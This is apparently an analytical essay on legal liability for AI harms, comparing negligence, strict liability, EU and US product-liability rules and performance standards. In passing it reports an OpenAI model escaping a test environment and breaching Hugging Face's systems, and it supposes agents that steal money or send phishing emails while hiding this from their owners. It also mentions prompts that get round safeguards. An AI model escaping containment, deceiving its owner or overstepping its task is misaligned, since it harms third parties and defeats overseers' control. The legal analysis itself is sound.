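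The developer could repeat its argument about the unexpected interaction when the jury considers proximate cause. Abungu says that a claim can fail there if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, but the old cases he cites favour the victims. In one, a railway collision sent an engine around a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander when people later moved the taxi. The courts treated both injuries as foreseeable. When a scheduling agent's error delays an operation and the patient dies, the chain of events is much more ordinary than in either case.

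The harder issue for the family may be whether the developer was careless. Juries consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and what precautions were available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent could ask a nurse before lowering a critical patient's priority, at a cost of $20,000 a year for each hospital. Without this step, one hospital in 1,000 would have a death each year, which the court values at $10 million. P × L is then $10,000, and leaving out the step is not careless. At one hospital in 100, P × L is $100,000, and it is.

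To do this calculation, a developer needs only a rough idea of how often such errors happen and how much harm they cause. It doesn't need to know why the agent makes them. This supports the view that developers can foresee enough to take precautions, even when they can't predict a particular failure.

Hindsight could also distort this calculation. P should be the probability as it appeared before the accident, but the jurors know that the patient died. If that makes them think of one in 1,000 as one in 100, they will find a careful developer negligent. Abungu notes that American courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but jurors may find this hard. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify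 the expense. Most of those who learned that a flood had occurred found the city negligent for not taking the precaution, and an instruction to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

Sympathy for the victim may add to this. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* reports research in which people rated harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person. Many hospital patients would surely count as vulnerable. Abungu's confidence that juries treat both sides fairly therefore needs more support than he gives it. Evidence from before the accident, such as test results and published incidents, would give jurors a firmer basis for their judgment and would help a developer that had tested its agent properly.

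### Developers who have little reason to look

Rane is concerned that developers produce so little of this evidence. Her "foreseeability paradox" is that people who use AI systems cannot predict harmful behaviour, while developers, who could investigate it given enough time and money, have the least incentive to do so.

Users are badly placed to foresee harm because they judge an AI system as they would a person. They expect a fluent speaker to have common sense, but a model can produce fluent language without it. AI systems also learn patterns that nobody would guess from their successes. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed very good at recognising wolves but had learned to recognise snowy backgrounds. She also discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. People know that pedestrians sometimes do this, but the car's software did not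 allow for it.

Developers cannot predict each of these failures either, but they know that such failures happen and can look for them using access to the model and its training data, which outsiders lack. Rane calls AI behaviour "foreseeably unforeseeable" and points out that the law already puts more of the burden on the party with more knowledge. One example is *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer carelessness when the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury and such accidents don't normally happen without carelessness.

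She proposes that regulators presume people will credit AI systems with human qualities, and that they make developers test for the resulting mistakes. Regulators would also presume that developers will not test thoroughly or share what they find without an incentive. Courts would start by presuming that AI behaviour is different from human behaviour and less predictable, and that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people.

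A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence of four kinds:

- a published analysis of the model's behaviour, including the ways it is likely to fail
- tests by independent parties on a representative sample of its real uses
- data and code with which outsiders can check the results, in confidence if necessary
- a review before anyone puts the model to a use for which nobody tested it

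With a self-driving car, a pedestrian would not have to foresee that software was driving, or that it would fail to recognise someone outside a crosswalk. To blame the pedestrian, the company would have to show that it had given a clear enough warning. Rane expects companies to publish more test data to protect themselves, which might lead a city to keep the cars off busy streets until they improve.

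These conditions are much harder to meet for a foundation model. A car does one task, and a company can test it on a representative sample of streets. Nobody can draw such a sample of a foundation model's real uses before its release, and a formal review of every new use would never end. A developer could more realistically test broad groups of uses, such as medical questions, and update the tests as it learns what customers do.

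The presumption against AI in dangerous settings is also too broad. It would count against the hospital agent even if the agent made fewer fatal errors than the staff who used to schedule operations, because none of the four kinds of evidence includes a comparison with human performance.

Rane also understates how much developers disclose. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish reports on safety tests for their major models, but she writes that they publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. A better complaint is that each company largely decides what to test and how much to reveal.

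Whether a duty to look would solve the incentive problem depends on how often injured people recover their losses. In the earlier example, testing for dosing errors had an even chance of finding a fault and cost €550,000 on average, including repairs. Suppose that an unrepaired fault causes €5 million of injuries, and that the developer ends up paying a share *r* of them. The average cost of *not* testing is then

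0.5 × r × €5,000,000 = €2,500,000 × r,

which exceeds €550,000 only if *r* is more than 22%. The share could easily be lower. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give the example of someone whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of AI, and who may never learn that AI was involved. A presumption against developers that have not tested would raise *r*, at least for victims who know whom to sue.

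A test report can also hurt the developer that wrote it, because a record of a fault is good evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. Rane's proposal would encourage openness only if courts gave developers enough credit for testing and disclosure to outweigh this risk. Courts would also have to distinguish developers that published a fault and dealt with it from those that published it and did nothing.

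### How much negligence law needs to change

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that scholars exaggerate how different AI is from other products. An AI spam filter learns its rules from examples, so its developer cannot predict how it will sort each message. Herbosch thinks this calls for targeted refinements to liability law rather than a new system. Abungu reads him as saying that a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable one would have foreseen the category of harm.

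Herbosch's comparison with medicine is helpful. When a doctor treats a patient badly, it is often unclear whether good treatment would have saved the patient, but courts have found ways to decide such cases without a complete account of how the body works. They could decide cases involving opaque models in a similar way. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under American product liability law, the victim of such a defect usually does not have to prove carelessness.

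He does see some real differences. Some AI systems are unusually complex and opaque, and some benefit many people who don't pay for them. If a developer has to pay for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit, liability may discourage it from building a system worth having. He also distinguishes between a driver who chooses an autonomous car and a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI, because only the driver can weigh the risk or decline it.

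Abungu and Herbosch differ mainly over whether the duty stage is a serious obstacle. If, as Choi says, defendants seldom win on duty, Abungu's reform would change few results. Abungu's best evidence that the reform would matter comes from Kentucky, where courts moved to a more categorical approach because judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial. The reform could therefore be worthwhile in states that still examine duty case by case, but unnecessary elsewhere.

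Much of the other work also builds on existing law. In October 2024 the ALI approved a project to draw principles for AI liability from established tort doctrines. Gabriel Weil's test is similar to Abungu's in asking whether the developer could anticipate the general risk, but Weil would have courts apply it when they consider proximate cause. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes adding a malfunction rule borrowed from product liability.

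### When someone else misuses the model

A developer may admit that the harm was foreseeable and still blame the person who used the model to cause it. A later act that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability is a *superseding cause*. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) reports that Tesla argued this way after a fatal crash in 2016, saying that the driver's carelessness was a more immediate cause than its programmers' work.

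RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, examines how American courts might apply this to AI. It finds that most would hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to cause deliberate or accidental harm, if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. This follows from the Third Restatement's risk standard. If releasing a model without safeguards against hacking was careless because someone might use it to hack, a hacker's crime does not break the causal chain between the release and the harm.

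Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without checking how criminals might misuse it or adding effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to create a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. The victims would have to show that the criminal could not have done this without the model, or with a version that had reasonable safeguards. They would also have to show that the misuse was foreseeable and that a careful company would have done more to prevent it. The company might answer that the criminal could have used a competitor's model instead.

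To show that a harm was foreseeable, victims could point to the warnings of AI experts and the precautions leading developers already take. A developer that publishes its concerns about hacking therefore makes it harder for its competitors to argue that nobody foresaw the danger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the defence might be helped by the novelty of many of these risks, which had not yet led to harm. That argument will be weaker after a few documented cases than it was in 2024.

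Proving that misuse was foreseeable may not be enough to make a developer liable. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, some courts require the misuse to have been especially easy to foresee, and others reject such claims for policy reasons. Some have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. States disagree about the liability of gun makers, and they may well disagree about that of AI developers too. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

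Even if a court accepts that misuse was foreseeable, the victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Any developer can foresee that criminals will use its model to write phishing emails. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails, the developer was probably not careless to release it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list more practical precautions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring models that the developer hosts, and releasing models in ways that make safeguards harder for others to remove.

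This last precaution matters most when a developer lets anyone download its model, because others may then be able to remove the safeguards through further training. Developers know that others do this. Abungu would let the jury decide whether whoever modified the model had changed it so much that its original developer should no longer be liable.

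## The view that liability should not depend on foreseeability

Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it was careless, and that depends on what it could have foreseen. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the defendant caused the harm, but not that the defendant did anything wrong. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If the rubble or the tiger injures somebody, whoever did the blasting or kept the tiger has to pay, even if they took reasonable precautions.

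### Weil's case for strict liability

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a foreseeable, serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, that courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable, hard-to-control AI systems the same way, and that state legislatures could instruct them to. A judge would still have to find that the activity carries a foreseeable risk, but the injured person would no longer have to show that a careful developer would have anticipated and prevented this sort of accident.

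Weil's main complaint about negligence, in *The case for AI liability* (2025), is that courts ask too narrow a question. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

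Suppose that releasing a model would cause $10 million of harm on average, and that a $2 million precaution would cut this to $4 million. The precaution prevents $6 million of harm for $2 million, so under Learned Hand's formula a developer that omits it is negligent. Strict liability would also lead the developer to take the precaution, because it costs $2 million and saves $6 million in damages.

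The two rules differ over who bears the remaining $4 million. Suppose the release earns the developer $3 million after it has paid for the precaution. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it was careful, so it releases the model even though society loses $1 million overall. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $4 million in damages, more than the release would earn, so it doesn't release the model.

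Weil also thinks liability works better than regulation when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost, whereas strict liability leaves that decision to the developer, which pays if it gets the decision wrong. Kevin Frazier objects in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways nobody intended. This objection is stronger against negligence, where a court must decide what a careful developer would have done, than against strict liability, where it mostly has to decide what caused the harm.

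### Damages for disasters that have not happened

Ordinary damages can't deter the worst disasters, because nobody can sue after human extinction and no company could pay for a million deaths. In a podcast interview (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), Weil puts the largest available insurance policies at about $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use. A developer has no financial reason to care whether an accident would kill ten thousand people or ten million, because either would bankrupt it.

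Weil's solution is punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would also pay for the disaster it risked. In the interview he imagines a system that might have killed a million people, with a probability of one in 10,000, or wiped out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the average number of deaths is

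(1/10,000 × 1,000,000) + (1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000) = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100,

or $81 billion at $10 million each. Weil would spread this sum over the accidents that do lead to lawsuits. If such a system could be expected to cause ten of them, each award would include $8.1 billion in punitive damages. If it had only an even chance of causing one, the award would have to be $162 billion, which few companies could pay.

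Almost all of the $81 billion comes from the chance of extinction, on which experts disagree deeply. If that chance were one in 100 million, the total would fall to $1.8 billion. Weil expects each side to call experts and the jury to choose a figure. He thinks the awards can be quite inaccurate without doing much damage, provided they are not too high or too low on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. But no one can check whether juries' estimates of extinction risk are right on average. The jury would also have to decide what the developers should have thought the risk was when they released the system, so the size of the award would still depend on foreseeability.

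The award should also depend on whether preventing the smaller accident would have helped prevent the disaster. Suppose an AI agent steals money and hides the theft from its owner. A developer that learns to prevent this has probably also made more dangerous deception less likely. Correcting a wrong medicine dose does much less to prevent a catastrophe. Without this adjustment, developers might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings and leave the larger danger in place. Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected disasters to come without such warnings.

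The law would have to change a good deal. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their size relative to compensatory damages, and no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. Weil therefore thinks such damages are more likely to come from legislation. He also wants legislatures to require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would first have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover.

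### A broader reading of foreseeability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also makes the more modest proposal mentioned earlier, that courts adopt a "capacious" reading of foreseeability when they decide proximate cause. This would help victims even under strict liability, because a developer could still argue that the harm was too remote.

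An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024) supports this for much the same reason as Abungu, which is that companies know AI systems may act against their makers' intentions and release them anyway. A broader reading of foreseeability is a smaller change than strict liability because a victim suing in negligence would still have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

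In 2026, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School published the most detailed reply to Weil. He mainly objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the release in the example also brings the public $5 million of benefit that the developer cannot charge for, perhaps because outside researchers use the model to find security faults.

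| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit after the precaution | $3 million | $3 million |
| Damages it expects to pay | nothing | $4 million |
| Does it release the model? | Yes | No |
| Result for society, with no public benefit | $1 million loss | No gain or loss |
| Result for society, with $5 million of public benefit | $4 million gain | No gain or loss |

In the last row, strict liability prevents a release that would have been worth $4 million to society. More generally, a release is worth making if

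π + e > h,

where π is the developer's profit after precautions, e the benefit it cannot capture and h the remaining harm. Under strict liability the developer releases only if π is greater than h, so it ignores e. Under negligence it releases whenever π is above zero, so it ignores both. If e were only $1 million, releases would be worthwhile above a profit of $3 million. Strict liability would then wrongly block those earning between $3 million and $4 million, while negligence would wrongly allow those earning less than $3 million. Which rule does better depends on how large the uncaptured benefits are. Ramakrishnan argues that they are especially large for foundation models, as they were for computers and the internet, but he doesn't measure them.

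Weil (2024) answers this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* by proposing that the government pay for the public benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, any subsidy above $1 million would make the release profitable again under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the developer trains the model. In his example, answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns the developer $1 million, benefits the public by a further $5 million and leads to $2 million of harm. Under strict liability the developer would pay for the harm, so it would save $1 million by teaching the model to refuse, even if it had already received a large subsidy for releasing the model. Only a payment for answering those particular questions would help, and a government would need such payments for thousands of uses. Ramakrishnan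 admits that negligence can also make developers too cautious, because lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes, but judges can dismiss weak claims early or rule that no duty exists.

He also denies that negligence is as narrow as Weil believes. Courts can find it careless to do something at all if nobody could do it safely. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good answer for a model that no responsible company would release, but not for the release that loses society $1 million, because a court is unlikely to condemn a useful model whose harms slightly outweigh its benefits.

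Strict liability for misuse would be even harder to defend. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into other people's crypto wallets. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay for every such theft. If a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, it also seems odd to hold the original developer liable for any resulting harm, since it had no reason to distrust the university.

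A narrower rule could cover only unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would avoid the programming example, but courts would have to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid without human help would probably count, but it is less clear whether one that can find faults in complicated software would. As more companies build such models, developers could also argue that the activity is no longer uncommon enough for strict liability. People who protect computer systems might also need the same hacking abilities as attackers. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule and would apply negligence, strict liability or product liability depending on the use and the harm.

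### Developers that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers a better reason to be careful when a disaster would bankrupt them, because extra care might persuade a jury that they owe nothing. Under strict liability, they would lose everything however careful they had been.

He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion disaster. The first three columns below come from his example, except that he gives no cost for doing nothing. The other two follow from his figures, assuming the developer can pay no more than $5 billion.

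| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's average cost under strict liability | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic ones. If courts reliably treated the advanced measures as reasonable care, negligence would work better, because the developer could spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to take the basic measures and risk bankruptcy than to spend $200 million to avoid an average cost of $60 million. So negligence has an advantage here,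 but a smaller one than Ramakrishnan suggests when he argues that it gives developers a significant incentive to adopt both stronger options.

Weil tries to solve the same problem with punitive damages, which would collect money before the disaster. Ramakrishnan instead concludes that no liability rule is enough, and that independent experts or officials need the power to check developers' precautions in advance. In 2024 he supported relying on tort law, but he writes that highly dangerous capabilities have emerged since.

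### Theft, internal use and open release

American product liability, another alternative to negligence, makes sellers liable for defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies only when somebody sells or distributes something, and a developer can cause serious harm without doing either.

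One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. If an employee steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people, negligence law can still apply even though the developer has sold nothing. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard it against theft by someone who might use it to kill.

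Developers also use powerful models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Ramakrishnan imagines an unreleased model that works as a sales agent on public message boards. It encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. Again, nobody has bought or received the model, but the developer might have been careless to use it this way.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and the model also breached several other services. Porcaro argues that safeguards will always be imperfect and that the company should pay for the damage they fail to prevent. But as he acknowledges, American courts have traditionally reserved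 this kind of strict liability for physical harm, and the model took data. Negligence law likewise seldom covers purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend it to AI agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person had committed them.

Product liability almost certainly doesn't apply to open release, where anyone can download the weights, if the developer had no commercial motive. Open release also makes harm harder to trace, because the developer has no log of what people do with downloaded copies. Strict liability could therefore encourage developers to release models openly. Under negligence, a jury could treat that choice as careless unless the developer had a good reason for it, such as allowing outside safety research.

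The examples of theft and internal use are strong arguments against relying on product liability alone. They are weaker arguments against Weil's proposal, which would apply to training and deployment whether or not the developer sold anything.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted a form of strict liability for defective products, including software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

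Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and a recital treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Under Article 10, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Article 7 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. To decide this, a court considers the product's "reasonably foreseeable use" and its ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but it concerns how people use the product, not whether the developer could have predicted the failure. Asking a general chatbot about medicines would probably count as a foreseeable use.

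Proving a defect in an opaque model could be very difficult, so Article 10 contains several presumptions. A court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as the court has ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

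If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but will find this hard without test records, so developers have a reason to keep good ones.

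Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. The test applies for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that hosts its model and can still update it has to keep up with new research. The defence would probably fail if a model gave someone the wrong medicine dose, because everyone in the industry knows that language models make factual mistakes. It would be more useful against harm from a type of behaviour that no researcher had seen or could detect.

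Developers will not have this defence in every country. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive, and Article 18 lets member states keep such rules. They can also introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product, if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest.

Article 11 also protects the makers of components. If an application provider builds a medicines assistant on a foundation model and the assistant is defective, the injured person can sue the provider, and also the developer if a defect in the model caused the problem. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the assistant's design or in the instructions the provider gave the developer. It might show, for example, that the provider had connected the model to an outdated drug database. Its case would be weaker if the model invented doses even when the database was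 correct.

The Directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its losses. Article 2 also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which leaves a gap much like the one Ramakrishnan found in American law.

How the Directive applies to text is less clear. According to one of its recitals, information is not a product. In *VI v Krone*, a 2021 case under the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmful health tip did not make the newspaper containing it defective. A developer might argue that a wrong dose is likewise only bad information. The patient would answer that the software produced the dose, and that software that invents doses is unsafe. The patient's argument seems better, but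 courts will have to decide.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. It would have helped victims whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as people whom a hiring system rejected unfairly. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). These victims still depend on national laws, which vary in how much they help with proof.

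### American proposals

Rhode Island's bill S0358, which Weil helped to design, would make developers strictly liable in a narrower set of cases. It covers people injured by an AI system they were not using. They would have to show that the system's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended this conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil gives the example of a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The developer would have to pay the victims because the user neither intended this conduct nor could reasonably have foreseen it.

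Some legal wrongs depend on a person's state of mind. The bill would let courts presume that an AI system had the state of mind they would infer from similar human conduct, unless the developer rebuts that presumption. AI Frontiers reported in June 2025 that the bill was before the state Senate's Judiciary Committee. In the same article, Frazier criticised the bill because a developer could be liable despite taking considerable care, which is what Weil intended.

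Unusually, the developer's strict liability under the bill depends on what people other than the developer could foresee. If a hospital's AI assistant gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital could probably have foreseen such an error, so the patient would have to sue the hospital, or sue the developer under ordinary negligence law. The better known a model's failure is, the less likely its developer is to be strictly liable for it.

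Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would apply when an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. All the frontier developers in the chain would be liable, while deployers and users would be exempt. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly.

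But the institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes an exception for open releases. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from later uses and modified versions, and only for five years. The compromise is understandable because the developer can't control what others do with the weights, but it revives the dispute over how specifically to describe a foreseeable harm. Existing law would also still govern most AI accidents, because they would fall below the threshold of 100 deaths. For the largest disasters, where a developer could pay only a fraction of the damages, Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy applies fully.

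The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI may have more influence on ordinary lawsuits. Judges often follow the institute's work where their state's law is unsettled, although the project's principles would not bind any court. The institute's projects usually take several years, and a final text needs approval from both its council and its members.

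## Outcome duties, detailed rules and risk-management duties

Liability lets a developer choose its own precautions, and mostly takes effect after somebody has been harmed. A legislature that wants precautions before release has to decide how much of that choice to take away. It can require the developer to achieve a set result, to take specified measures, or to work out for itself what could go wrong and address it. Regulators of oil, food and chemicals have tried all three approaches, but their experience comes from products with far fewer uses than a foundation model.

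### Measured standards and general duties

Lawyers use "outcome-based" for two different kinds of law. A *performance standard* requires a measurable result, such as no more than one wrong dose in 100,000 answers. A *general duty* requires a company to be safe, or to take reasonable care, and a regulator or court decides later whether it complied.

The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of safety rules for pipelines and offshore oil, gives examples of a specific requirement and a general duty. British offshore platforms must carry lifeboats with places for 150% of the people on board, which an inspector can check by counting seats. American employers have a general duty to remove recognisable hazards from the workplace, and an inspector can't check that with a simple count.

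A developer can test its model against a performance standard before release to find out whether it complies, but under a general duty it may not find out until there is a dispute. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) therefore treats binding but unmeasurable principles, such as those in a Brazilian AI bill, as working much like after-the-fact liability. The AI Act's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" is also unmeasurable until someone sets a numerical threshold, as was the duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047. When a company asks for outcome-oriented measures, as Microsoft has, it therefore matters whether the company would accept a numerical threshold.

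Vague requirements can also be hard to enforce. New Zealand adopted flexible performance requirements for buildings, but enforcement failed because officials could not reliably tell whether a building met them.

The best argument for a measured standard is that it lets the developer find the cheapest or most effective method, and change it later. American pipeline rules set the maximum operating pressure by formula. The designer can comply by using different steel, thicker walls or another way of making the pipe, and nobody has to amend the rule when a better steel becomes available. A developer with a limit on dosing errors could retrain its model, make it look up doses in a database, or use a technique that did not exist when the legislature passed the law.

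The stricter a limit is, the less freedom companies have in how they meet it. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90%. Only catalytic converters could achieve that at the time, so most engine makers had to fit them, much as if the agency had ordered it.

A limit can also leave out something people value. Medicine packaging that meets a standard for keeping children out may also be too hard for many adults to open. Similarly, a model that refuses every question about medicines would meet the dosing limit, because it never states a wrong dose, but it would be useless to a nurse.

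### How many tests a low error rate needs

Very low error rates take an enormous number of tests to demonstrate. Suppose a model has an error rate p, and its developer asks it n independent questions. The chance that it makes no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does make none, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the value of p for which

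(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical *rule of three*, zero failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the model answers 30,000 dosing questions without error, the result therefore supports a claimed error rate below one in 10,000, but not a lower one. Supporting a limit of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 error-free answers, and a limit of one in a million takes three million.

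Because such a test allows no errors, even a good model may fail it. If the legal limit is one error in 100,000 answers, a model that errs once in 200,000 has half the permitted error rate. In 300,000 questions it will still make 1.5 errors on average, and it has only a 22% chance of making none. The developer could decide beforehand to allow one error, but would then have to ask about 474,000 questions. For a roughly three-in-four chance of passing the original test, the model's error rate would have to be a tenth of the legal limit.

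If the regulator has to prove a breach, 30,000 questions may be enough. A model that just met the limit of one error in 100,000 answers would make two or more errors in 30,000 questions less than 4% of the time, so two errors are good evidence that a model exceeds the limit. A model that errs once in 10,000 answers would make at least two errors about 80% of the time. The developer of a good model, by contrast, needs at least 300,000 questions to prove that it complies. A legislature that is mainly worried about gross failures could therefore save a lot of testing by putting the burden of proof on the regulator.

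At the €50,000 assumed earlier for 30,000 questions, three million would cost €5 million. A large developer could afford that for medicine doses, but hardly for every hazard its model might present. It could save money by using another model to mark the answers. If the marking model missed 10% of errors at random, the developer would need about 3.3 million questions instead of three million, a small increase. But if both models were wrong about a drug in the same way, the marking model would miss that error every time.

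The trials must be independent, which is a bigger problem than their cost. A developer could produce three million questions by rewording 1,000 questions 3,000 times each, but a model that is wrong about one drug will probably be wrong in most of the rewordings. The questions must also resemble those people will ask, which the developer does not fully know before release.

The rule of three is little help with deliberate misuse either. Coglianese and Crum note that users can sometimes get round a model's safeguards with a few cleverly worded prompts. These users choose their prompts deliberately and can keep trying until one works, so a failure rate of one in a million in ordinary use offers little reassurance.

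### Products tuned to pass the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of products designed to cheat on a test. Their software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers in a laboratory. It ran the pollution controls at full strength during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US government made this public in September 2015, after researchers had measured the emissions of some of the cars while driving them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

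American law limited emissions and also banned such "defeat devices", so its performance standard relied on a prescriptive rule about how car makers could meet it.

A company can also do well on a test without cheating and still miss the test's purpose. The National Academies compare this to teaching to the test. An AI developer that trains its model on published test questions may raise the model's score more than its accuracy in practice. The questions may also get into the training data by accident, because developers train on so much of the web. Either way, the model could answer every test question correctly and still be unreliable on the questions nurses ask.

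Regulators could make this harder by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. They could also measure performance in use, as the researchers did with the cars. For a model, this would mean checking a sample of real answers, with suitable privacy protections. The National Academies suggest also tracking measures outside the standard, since these may reveal that a company has tuned its product to one number.

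Performance standards work better for products with a single job. In a companion article, *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum say that an AI-assisted braking system could reasonably be required to pass the same test as any other brakes. They would also consider standards for a foundation model used for a single task, such as checking legal citations. They contrast these cases with a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and then lets it answer customers' questions about allergens. A standard for taking orders accurately would not cover the allergen answers, which could kill someone if they were wrong. This suggests setting most measured limits for the application provider's product, where the model's purpose is known.

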